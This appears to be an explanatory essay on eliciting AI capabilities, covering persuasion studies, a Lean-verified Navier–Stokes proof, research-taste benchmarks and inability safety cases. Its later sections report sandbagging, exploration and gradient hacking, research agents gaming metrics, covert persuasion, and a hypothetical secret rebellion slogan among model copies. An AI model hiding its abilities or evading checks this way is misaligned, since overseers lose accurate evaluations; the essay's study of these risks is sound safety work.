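When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and about 37 without them. An evaluator who had capped the length of replies, perhaps to make the comparison fair, would have concluded that the AI was only as good as champions.

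In the last experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That multiple is rough because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is much more certain (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

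Claude had a different prompt for this, which focused on what a donation achieves. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had found that effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. A reward model trained on opinions might therefore pick the wrong replies for a fundraiser.

### One conversation or eight weeks

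The design of an experiment can affect measured persuasiveness more than the choice of model does. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a far larger difference. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

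Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. (The 21 isn't comparable with the effects in the tables above, which are averages on a 100-point scale.)

An evaluator who had run only the covert version might have reported that chatbots can barely persuade anyone, but the open conversation shows that the chatbots had the ability. Still, the covert trial also measured how often the policy came up, which is closer to what a worried government wants to know. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That conclusion about danger is reasonable, but it leaves open what a chatbot could do by steering conversations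 towards the subject.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar case from the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. If talking to the chatbot moved each of those people by 10 points, the average effect across everyone contacted would be 0.17 points. The lack of any visible effect on the elections is therefore much better evidence of how few people listen than of how persuasive the model is to those who do.

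### What a measurement costs

Small effects are expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of d points between two groups, an evaluator needs roughly

people per group = 16 × (s/d)²

where s is how widely people's final opinions scatter once she has allowed for their starting opinions. Suppose s is 15 points. A 5-point difference then takes 144 people per group, a 1-point difference takes 3,600, and the 0.17-point average in the texting example would take about 125,000.

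Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, comparing two prompts with 3,600 people per prompt, for 15 minutes each, costs about £22,000. Chen, Kalla and Le used 19,145 people to compare seven models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). An evaluator who wants to try hundreds of prompts, as she might with a programming task, can't afford to measure them all this way.

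Most of these studies also measure the effect minutes after the conversation. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Five to ten months after the 2026 opinion experiments, a follow-up with participants found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations. A reward model trained on immediate changes is not trained to favor arguments with lasting effects.

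The participants are also unusual because they volunteered for paid studies and gave the models their full attention, which few voters would do. The models' lead held up in most of the subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but everyone in those subgroups had also volunteered.

### Experiments nobody should run

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning by deceiving them. Ordinary political arguments are fairly safe to test, but testing manipulation realistically means deceiving someone.

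*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know that it is trying to, so telling participants the truth can change the result. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyse a field experiment that did not tell them, in which AI agents argued covertly with users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The researchers who ran it stopped after an ethical backlash.

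Researchers can test some harmful persuasion if they can undo its effects. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each of 3,996 Americans talked with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and a later correction reversed the increase. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. This reflects well on its safeguards, but the experiment can't show how persuasive it would have been without them.

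### Simulated audiences

Using an AI model as the audience would avoid most of the cost and all of the harm to participants, but the measurement would again depend on a judge of uncertain quality.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested such judges on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. The best, GPT-5.5, was wrong 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error counts imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies but also 75% of the unsuccessful ones.

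Predicting one stranger's reaction is hard, and a human judge might not do much better. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters, so a panel of them would mostly repeat the same mistakes. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people responded better to new material.

Averages over many people are easier to predict. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), estimates from GPT-4 correlated at 0.85 with 476 effects measured in real survey experiments, and were on average at least as good as human forecasts. A high correlation is useful for ranking messages, but the estimated size of every effect could still be wrong. This correlation also comes from experiments that differed a lot from one another, whereas an elicitor may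 be choosing between 12 similar replies.

Simulated audiences can also respond when real ones don't. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model replace emotive words in a liberal news outlet's headlines, hoping conservatives would trust the headlines more. Simulated conservatives from all six models tested responded, but 179 real Republicans showed no effect. A more thorough rewrite worked on real readers, and the simulations mostly got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated some of them. Three of the models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur.

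The 2025 reward model is a kind of simulated audience, with the advantage that it learned from real changes of opinion. Yet in the second of the three experiments, using it to choose replies made finished models no more persuasive (−0.08 points). Hackenburg and colleagues discovered this only because they tested the chosen replies on real people. An evaluator could use a simulated audience to cut hundreds of prompts to a handful and spend her budget testing those on people, but she would miss any good prompt the simulation had rejected.

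## Mathematics and AI research, with and without a proof checker

One computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language, whereas measuring persuasion takes thousands of people. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, every step must follow from definitions, axioms and theorems already established. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The word "sorry" marks a gap that the author means to fill later, and a finished proof can't contain any such gaps.

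Lean's kernel almost never accepts a wrong proof, so an elicitor can use it to find the correct proofs even when a model succeeds only once in a million attempts. She can do this without following the proofs, as long as she makes sure that Lean is checking the theorem she cares about.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The company was training a new internal model, and researchers tested it on every open Millennium problem and a few other hard ones. A group of about 10,000 agents running on the model produced a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write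 it in Lean and check it. Because the proof was checked in Lean, nobody had to read the agents' 2.7 million messages to know that it was right.

People still made several important choices. They started the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the new solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups.

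None of this required knowing how to solve the problem, and the ideas in the follow-up prompts came from the agents' own work. But the researchers had to see why the frictionless result mattered and pay for the computing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

A formal check also can't show where a proof's ideas came from. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw the unpublished work of a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from that team's use of its products helped improve its models. The source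 of the ideas affects how much of the discovery to credit to the model, but not whether the theorem is true.

### Is it the right theorem?

The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and settling any one is enough. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the collection of Lean files that accompanies the proof, covers the two versions in which the flow breaks down. In the main one, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.

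Every condition in that sentence matters. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found singularities, but with forces that weren't smooth enough for the prize. If the formal statement had not required the force to be smooth, it would have described a much easier problem, and Lean would still have accepted a proof of it.

Mistakes of this kind are a real danger. Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed an earlier formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem on a forum for Lean users, and Skrivan thought it was wrong. One objection was that it treated T, apparently the length of time a solution lasts, as a real number, which can't be infinite. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a statement that required only that would be easy to prove.

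Rute (2025) recommends *challenge files*, which state a theorem and leave its proof blank. A tool called Comparator can then check that a submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. OpenAI provides instructions for checking its work this way, so a sceptic doesn't have to search the whole proof for a place where the statement might have changed. But Rute points out that the challenge file may state the theorem wrongly, so someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. That takes some expertise, though far less than finding the proof. An expert had already done the hardest part for the Clay Institute by writing down precisely what would count as a solution.

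### A correct theorem with a doubtful explanation

OpenAI also published a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Lean version doesn't show that the prose version is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with an example from school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original equals 1. When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a different, valid proof.

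Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files. To bound a certain function's derivatives, the written proof uses four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean proof uses five. A bound on the effect of pressure also differs between the two versions, in both its form and the argument for it. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written version needs the same peer review as any other proof. They also show that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, though this is a worst-case result, and an elicitor usually has only one short statement to check.

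These mismatches don't matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether AI can prove the theorem, but they matter more if she wants to know which model can. The internal model found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. If GPT-6 Astra had to repair gaps while writing it, the proof is partly evidence of its own ability.

She would also need a different check if she wanted new mathematical ideas, because Lean can't measure how much a proof teaches its readers. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

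### Research judgement with a score

Developers track whether models can do AI research because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of later models. Some of this work can be scored. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent succeeds by raising another model's test results. *Research taste* is harder to check. It means judgement about which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made part of it checkable in *TasteVal* by choosing the problems themselves.

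The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. A program scores each solution, usually in under ten minutes. The model under test acts as the researcher but can't write or run the code for its experiments. It describes each experiment to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes and runs the code and reports the results. The researcher sees its score on one set of data, but the final score comes from another set that it never sees. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

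Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job, with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

If the expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. When their final scores differ, the comparison uses the lower one. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. It refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone made almost no difference.

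Good ideas show up as less computing for the same score, so an evaluator without the research taste to judge each experiment could still run the test and read off the result. The expertise went into designing the test. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, then went through three rounds of review in which people and AI systems tried to break it. The designers needed problems that could be scored quickly and reliably. Because each task comes with its problem already chosen, it can't test whether a model would choose a good one.

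The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the compute used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which the model never saw its score or learned exactly how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted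 the real score poorly. An evaluator who can check the results can therefore study how a model works without a check.

### Tasks that may only look uncheckable

Models are worse at work without a score. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so developers can train models most effectively on tasks where attempts can be checked. But a task may look uncheckable partly because current models are so bad at it.

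In August 2026 a researcher made this case by giving 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, the same task three times each. The models had to reproduce a published experiment in which two programs argue about which digit a picture shows, revealing a few pixels at a time to a third program that judges. A correct version had to meet 14 requirements.

The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but nearly every attempt missed at least one until GPT-5, so the ability seems to appear suddenly if only complete successes count. Similarly, a biology plan can score well on a 14-item rubric and still fail. If the items are independent, raising the chance of meeting each one from 80% to 95% raises the chance of meeting all 14 from 4% to almost 50%.

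The researcher argues that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on, because the attempts were so far from correct that checking them against the list of requirements would have shown little difference between them. The same list became useful once models began to get parts of the experiment right. Greenblatt and colleagues had the same problem with the locked model that produced only random text.

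This is a good reason not to assume a task can never be checked, but it comes from one example. The researcher could list the requirements only because someone had already done the experiment, and nobody can write such a list for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

### Choosing what to study

Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that in open-ended research, someone has to choose a direction before there is any objective to verify. Finding out whether the choice was good may then take months of experiments. OpenAI's researchers got an encouraging sign from the frictionless problem within days, and they could trust it. But a researcher exploring a new idea for training models may get only ambiguous results for a long time, and an elicitor who knows less than the researcher will struggle to tell a promising project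 from a dead end.

She could ask experts to judge the plan instead of waiting, but they often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the better proposal in each pair, and the correct answer is the one experienced researchers preferred. At first, other researchers agreed with these preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussing the scores and keeping only the confident ones raised this to 68%. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the finished benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the projects, so even answers that everyone agrees on could be wrong.

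Good writing makes weak plans harder to spot. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 90,000 research proposals from AI models and had experts review some of them alongside recent human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. A lay elicitor can judge presentation fairly well, so she would be relying on the least informative quality.

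Long projects also leave little room for trial and error. Opus 5.5's 42 runs on TasteVal cost about $12,000. At $3 million each, roughly the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort, 42 attempts would cost $126 million. An elicitor who can afford only one or two attempts can't try many prompts or workflows, and may have no successes to train the model on.

An automatic score can make matters worse if it replaces the original question. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes research agents that gradually start improving whatever number they have instead of testing the idea behind the experiment. Its system makes the agent write down a prediction before each experiment and stores it with the result on a card that no one can change afterwards. An evaluator can then check the prediction against the result within hours or days, even if the value of the whole project stays unclear.

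Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models are about halfway between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. However, a model can forecast a score without knowing whether that score was worth improving.

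### Missing ability or missing elicitation?

Models may do poorly on open-ended research because they lack the ability or because the evaluator failed to elicit it, and there is evidence for both. On *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 48% of the time with low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest setting. An evaluator who had tried only low effort would have reported that the model was guessing. With 92 pairs, chance alone could move either figure by about 10 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A commenter objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements but the models could not. The reply was that varying the models' reasoning effort is a more principled way to compare them, but that doesn't settle whether a discussion would have helped.

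Jaffe and Sherburn tried a similar change in TasteVal, making Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began to write down predictions and read more of the literature, and it needed less compute by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. Letting a model write its own code also made no clear difference, which suggests that dividing the work with a coding agent hadn't lowered its measured ability much. Jaffe and Sherburn still describe their elicitation as limited. One commenter's main worries about *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* were under-elicitation and the small number of papers in the test.

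Other results look more like missing ability. Trehan and Chopra compared the research directions models chose with those human authors had proposed, and the differences mostly persisted when the prompts changed. But they don't treat the human choices as correct, so a persistent difference may only reflect a different preference. Zhong and colleagues found that proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews, which makes it less likely that the models were seeing opportunities people had missed. Reviewers can underrate unfamiliar ideas, though, and nobody tested whether better prompts would have produced better proposals.

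Failing to invent something isn't strong evidence of inability unless the task calls for invention. Among 540 of the models' final solutions in TasteVal, none contained a major component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either. Forty hours on one processor may be too little time to develop such a component, or the tasks may reward careful use of existing methods.

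An evaluator could learn more by testing the stages of a project separately. She might give the model a promising direction chosen by experts and see whether it can develop a concrete plan. *IdeaTaste* suggests that this is the harder part for current models, which often choose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely reach the same specific approaches. She could also ask the model to choose between a strong plan and a weak one. If it chooses well but rarely proposes strong plans, asking for many proposals and letting it select among them might reveal ability that a single request misses. If it chooses badly even with plenty of time and varied prompts, it more likely lacks the ability.

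Knowing which research plan was strong requires results, and the best source may be a laboratory's unpublished projects. A model can't have read about those, and the laboratory already knows how they turned out. The laboratory could show the model the original options and see whether it picks the ones that worked. But these records cover only the directions someone tried, so a model that proposed a better one would get no credit.

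## What an elicitor's failure shows about a model's limits

When a model never proposes a good research plan, the evaluator can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or she asked badly. This uncertainty applies to any ability she fails to elicit, however many times she tries. One success that she recognises is enough to show that a model can do a task, so her best result is a *lower bound*, a level the model can at least reach. An *inability claim* (that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do a dangerous task) needs an *upper bound*, a level the model can't exceed.

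Failure is still evidence, and how much depends on the quality of the search. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a probability q that the model has the ability, and her method would find the ability with probability d if it were there. After a failed search,

chance that the ability is there = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

If there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, failing to find it with a method that finds such abilities 90% of the time lowers the chance to 4%. The chance falls to 18% if the method finds them half the time, and only to 28% if it finds them a tenth of the time. A weak elicitor may well have a low detection rate, d, and she can't tell what it is from the failure alone.

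### Standing in for a misuser or for the model

How good the search has to be depends on whose success the evaluator wants to rule out. Josh Clymer drew this distinction in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025). (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.)

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model with prompts, tools or further training. The evaluator has a team play the adversary, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as the real adversaries. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and are each probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, the terrorists would probably fail too, even if a better team would have succeeded.

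A weak elicitor can be good enough for testing the risk of misuse. If someone with no training in biology spends three months failing to get a usable protocol from a model, that is some evidence about what other untrained people could get in three months. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in a footnote to *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023) that a test for misuse should be accurate as long as the evaluator is about as good at eliciting the dangerous behaviour as the people she is worried about.

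An elicitor has to match misusers in effort and access as well as skill. A thousand misusers with 20 attempts each have 20,000 attempts between them. The same reasoning applies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One goal in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, is for its internal team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

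*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) suggests giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone leaks them, because attackers can then do the same.

The match also goes out of date. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes drawn out a model's latent abilities long after its release. Clymer accepts that no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", so he suggests that the developer keep the model on its own servers, repeat the tests as methods improve and step in if the results get worse. A developer that has published its model can still repeat the tests, but it can't withdraw the model.

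*Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the dangerous behaviour that real use might bring out but the test didn't. The obvious case is a model that sandbags when it thinks it is being tested. Such a model would use its ability for its own ends, so it doesn't need anyone to find the right prompt. The elicitor therefore can't just match the skill of a human misuser. She has to reach the model's real ceiling, or get close enough for a safety margin to cover the rest. If she can't, her failure is little evidence about this risk, no matter how many human attackers would also have failed.

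### When training should bring out the real limit

An evaluator can avoid the problem if she has good reason to think the model isn't holding back. Clymer suggests checking whether the model can come up with ways to sandbag, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does surprisingly badly on tasks that should be easy. A model that holds back on only a few tasks will tend to stand out, while one that holds back on many has to keep doing so despite engineers' efforts to improve its performance on them.

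In January 2025 Clymer thought models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Developers can rely less and less on that assumption. Anthropic's current policy warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

The alternative is to train the model on the dangerous task. In Clymer's analysis, this removes underperformance under three conditions.

1. A model that would hold back on the test also holds back during training.
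2. Holding back earns it a worse score.
3. The training procedure then gets rid of the behaviour.

Limited data can break the first condition. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five and tests on the other five, and one of the test tasks is colluding with another AI. If the model holds back only on collusion, it does its best throughout training, so training has no underperformance to correct. Oak, the model in the sandbagging game that held back only on hacking, behaved similarly.

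A model that holds back earns a worse score only if the elicitor can recognise good work. If people can neither identify competent output nor demonstrate it themselves, Clymer sees no reason to expect training to bring the ability out. Training may instead teach the model to exploit the graders' mistakes. This is the most serious difficulty for a weak elicitor, because she gets the same null result whether the model never did the task well or did it well without anyone noticing.

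A person can spend a week judging something that an agent produced in five minutes, so Clymer thinks the problem may arise only when models are far above human level. But a model that is worse than people overall can still be much better at something specific. For instance, it might recognise the owner of an anonymous Twitter account by the writing style when a tester in a hurry would not.

Training a model on good demonstrations can put an upper bound on its ability. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, this training brings out performance up to the level of the demonstrations or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. If a model trained on grandmasters' chess games still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably never had a grandmaster's ability. But a model that plays like a grandmaster after this training may have been far better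 all along, and the training doesn't show how much better.

The upper bound may not hold when a model needs to work differently from a person. Clymer notes that the agents tested on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model that fails at hacking while imitating a human expert might succeed if it divided up the work in its own way.

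Researchers also disagree about how easily a model could keep sandbagging through this kind of training. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued that evaluators can probably trust fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tested task until models are well beyond human level. To defeat it, a model would need *gradient hacking*, or thinking in ways that steer how training changes it, which would require detailed knowledge of its own workings.

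Clymer worries more about "boring failures". Demonstrations are expensive, so an evaluator may have too few. Training may not remove occasional sandbagging if it barely affects the training score, which matters if one success is enough to cause harm. And some future models may learn over weeks of use in ways that developers can't train directly. The experiments with locked models ease the first worry, since a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, but they have little bearing on the other two.

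### Naming the strategy that a model avoids

When nobody can demonstrate a task, the evaluator can still use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score. Hubinger worried that the model might respond with *exploration hacking*, deliberately avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward. Jang and colleagues trained models that did this.

Hubinger suggested fine-tuning the model on weak human demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This can work even on a model that tries to hide its ability, provided the model can't tell which cases people are able to demonstrate. But sometimes it can. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to examine its own internal workings for signs of deception, and she has demonstrations only from other models. If this model is deceptive and nobody has caught it, it can infer that nobody knows how to demonstrate the right answer in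 its case.

Clymer credits Hubinger with another reply. If a model avoids a promising approach, the overseer can ask, "why don't you try pursuing strategy X?" and check that it does. She only has to think of X and tell a real attempt from a half-hearted one, even if she couldn't carry out X herself. Clymer proposes automating this with two other models. One, trained on the strategies that people suggest after long thought, would make suggestions, and the other would verify that the subject model carried them out with the expected skill. If the performance looked suspiciously poor, a person would write a better attempt for the subject model to learn from.

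A lay evaluator can direct a model to use well-known strategies. For example, she can tell it to look for memory-safety bugs without knowing how to find one. But this doesn't work when the strategy depends on something only the model knows. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes a hypothetical model that discovered an unknown flaw in Linux while training on the system's code. An evaluator who rewards it for breaking into Linux machines can tell it to look for flaws, but it can search everywhere except the right place, and she wouldn't notice because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

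A commenter on Carlsmith's post gives a more extreme example, a secret slogan that copies of a model would use to tell one another that it was time to rebel. Overseers could easily check whether a phrase was the slogan by showing it to another copy and watching what happened. But they couldn't suggest the phrase themselves, and to hide it the model would only have to avoid saying it. The commenter has no idea whether a real model would have such a slogan.

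Other strategies aren't secret, but there are too many to list. For instance, there are many ways a model could hide a message in innocent-looking text. Clymer points out that the model may be much better at some than others, and people may not be able to guess which.

In Carlsmith's account, the overseers have one advantage because the model can't be sure what they know. If it deliberately fails at a task they can demonstrate, they can train it on demonstrations, which may alter the motives it was trying to protect. It therefore takes a risk whenever it holds back on a task that a person or another AI might be able to do. This risk deters sandbagging only while the model is uncertain, so it offers no protection in the case of the slogan.

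Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends starting reinforcement learning from high-quality human examples, so that the model has to look for strategies at least as good as those. A commenter discussing the paper argued that training a model to a given level while ruling out sandbagging seems to require an ability to explore near that level. If so, an elicitor might find an ability in a model that she lacks herself, but she would need something close to that ability to show that a model doesn't have it.

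In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise. They tested the techniques against three realistic difficulties, and none did reliably well.

### How developers argue that a model can't

Developers can set out an inability claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the system lacks them, and so couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, helped write a template for safety cases about hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Using the template, the developer describes how a model could cause harm,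 derives test tasks from those descriptions, chooses the test conditions and connects the results to the overall claim.

A developer can test for a dangerous act directly or for a skill it requires, such as strategic planning. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that tests for dangerous capabilities assume the model is doing its best. Once a model has convincingly shown a dangerous ability, its developer can't claim that it lacks the ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from such a model, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

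Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it understood its situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Six outside reviewers examined the argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. If a model could do similar damage openly, even perfect evidence that it lacked stealth wouldn't rule out severe harm.

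DeepMind also builds in a safety margin by setting an *alert threshold* below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays under the threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the dangerous level. Poor elicitation can use up this margin without anyone noticing. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 80 and the alert threshold is 60. A model that scores 55 appears to be 25 points below the dangerous level. If better elicitation would have raised its score to 70, it should have set off the alert, and only 10 points remain for progress before the next test.

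The reviewers also complained that the safety case didn't list the observations that would invalidate it. This is a serious gap because some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a model more useful, and the developer is working to improve them.

Anthropic (2025) was more explicit about its elicitation in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued in part that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. Anthropic based this claim partly on three tests.

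| Test | What the model had to do | Elicitation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Carry out a harmful task alongside a harmless one without getting caught | Prompting and some unsuccessful small-scale fine-tuning | No competent performance |
| Research sandbagging | Do machine-learning research badly without a weaker model noticing | Prompts refined by hand | About as good as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
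| Subversion strategy | Misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed once | Standard prompt only | Extremely poor in the conditions most like real use |

Anthropic said that it was "not highly confident in our elicitation on any of these tasks" and that better prompts might noticeably improve the results. It still thought that deliberate deception by Opus 4 was very unlikely to have distorted the results, because the model's reasoning was monitored during the tests. To deceive undetected, Opus 4 would have had to recognise the tests and hide its motives without reasoning about either in writing.

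The same report has stronger evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks. Anthropic had tried hard to train it to be reliable, since unreliability limits how widely the company can use a model. Nobody had tried as hard to train it to cover its tracks, so the failures in the table are weaker evidence that it couldn't do so.

Tests like these lose their value once models pass them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The standard left a small safety margin, allowing for modest improvements in workflow or tools over the following three months. Employees who use a model every day may know more about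 its limits than a fixed test can measure, but only for the kinds of work they have tried with it.

Benzinga (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research, because the company's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from automated research "low".

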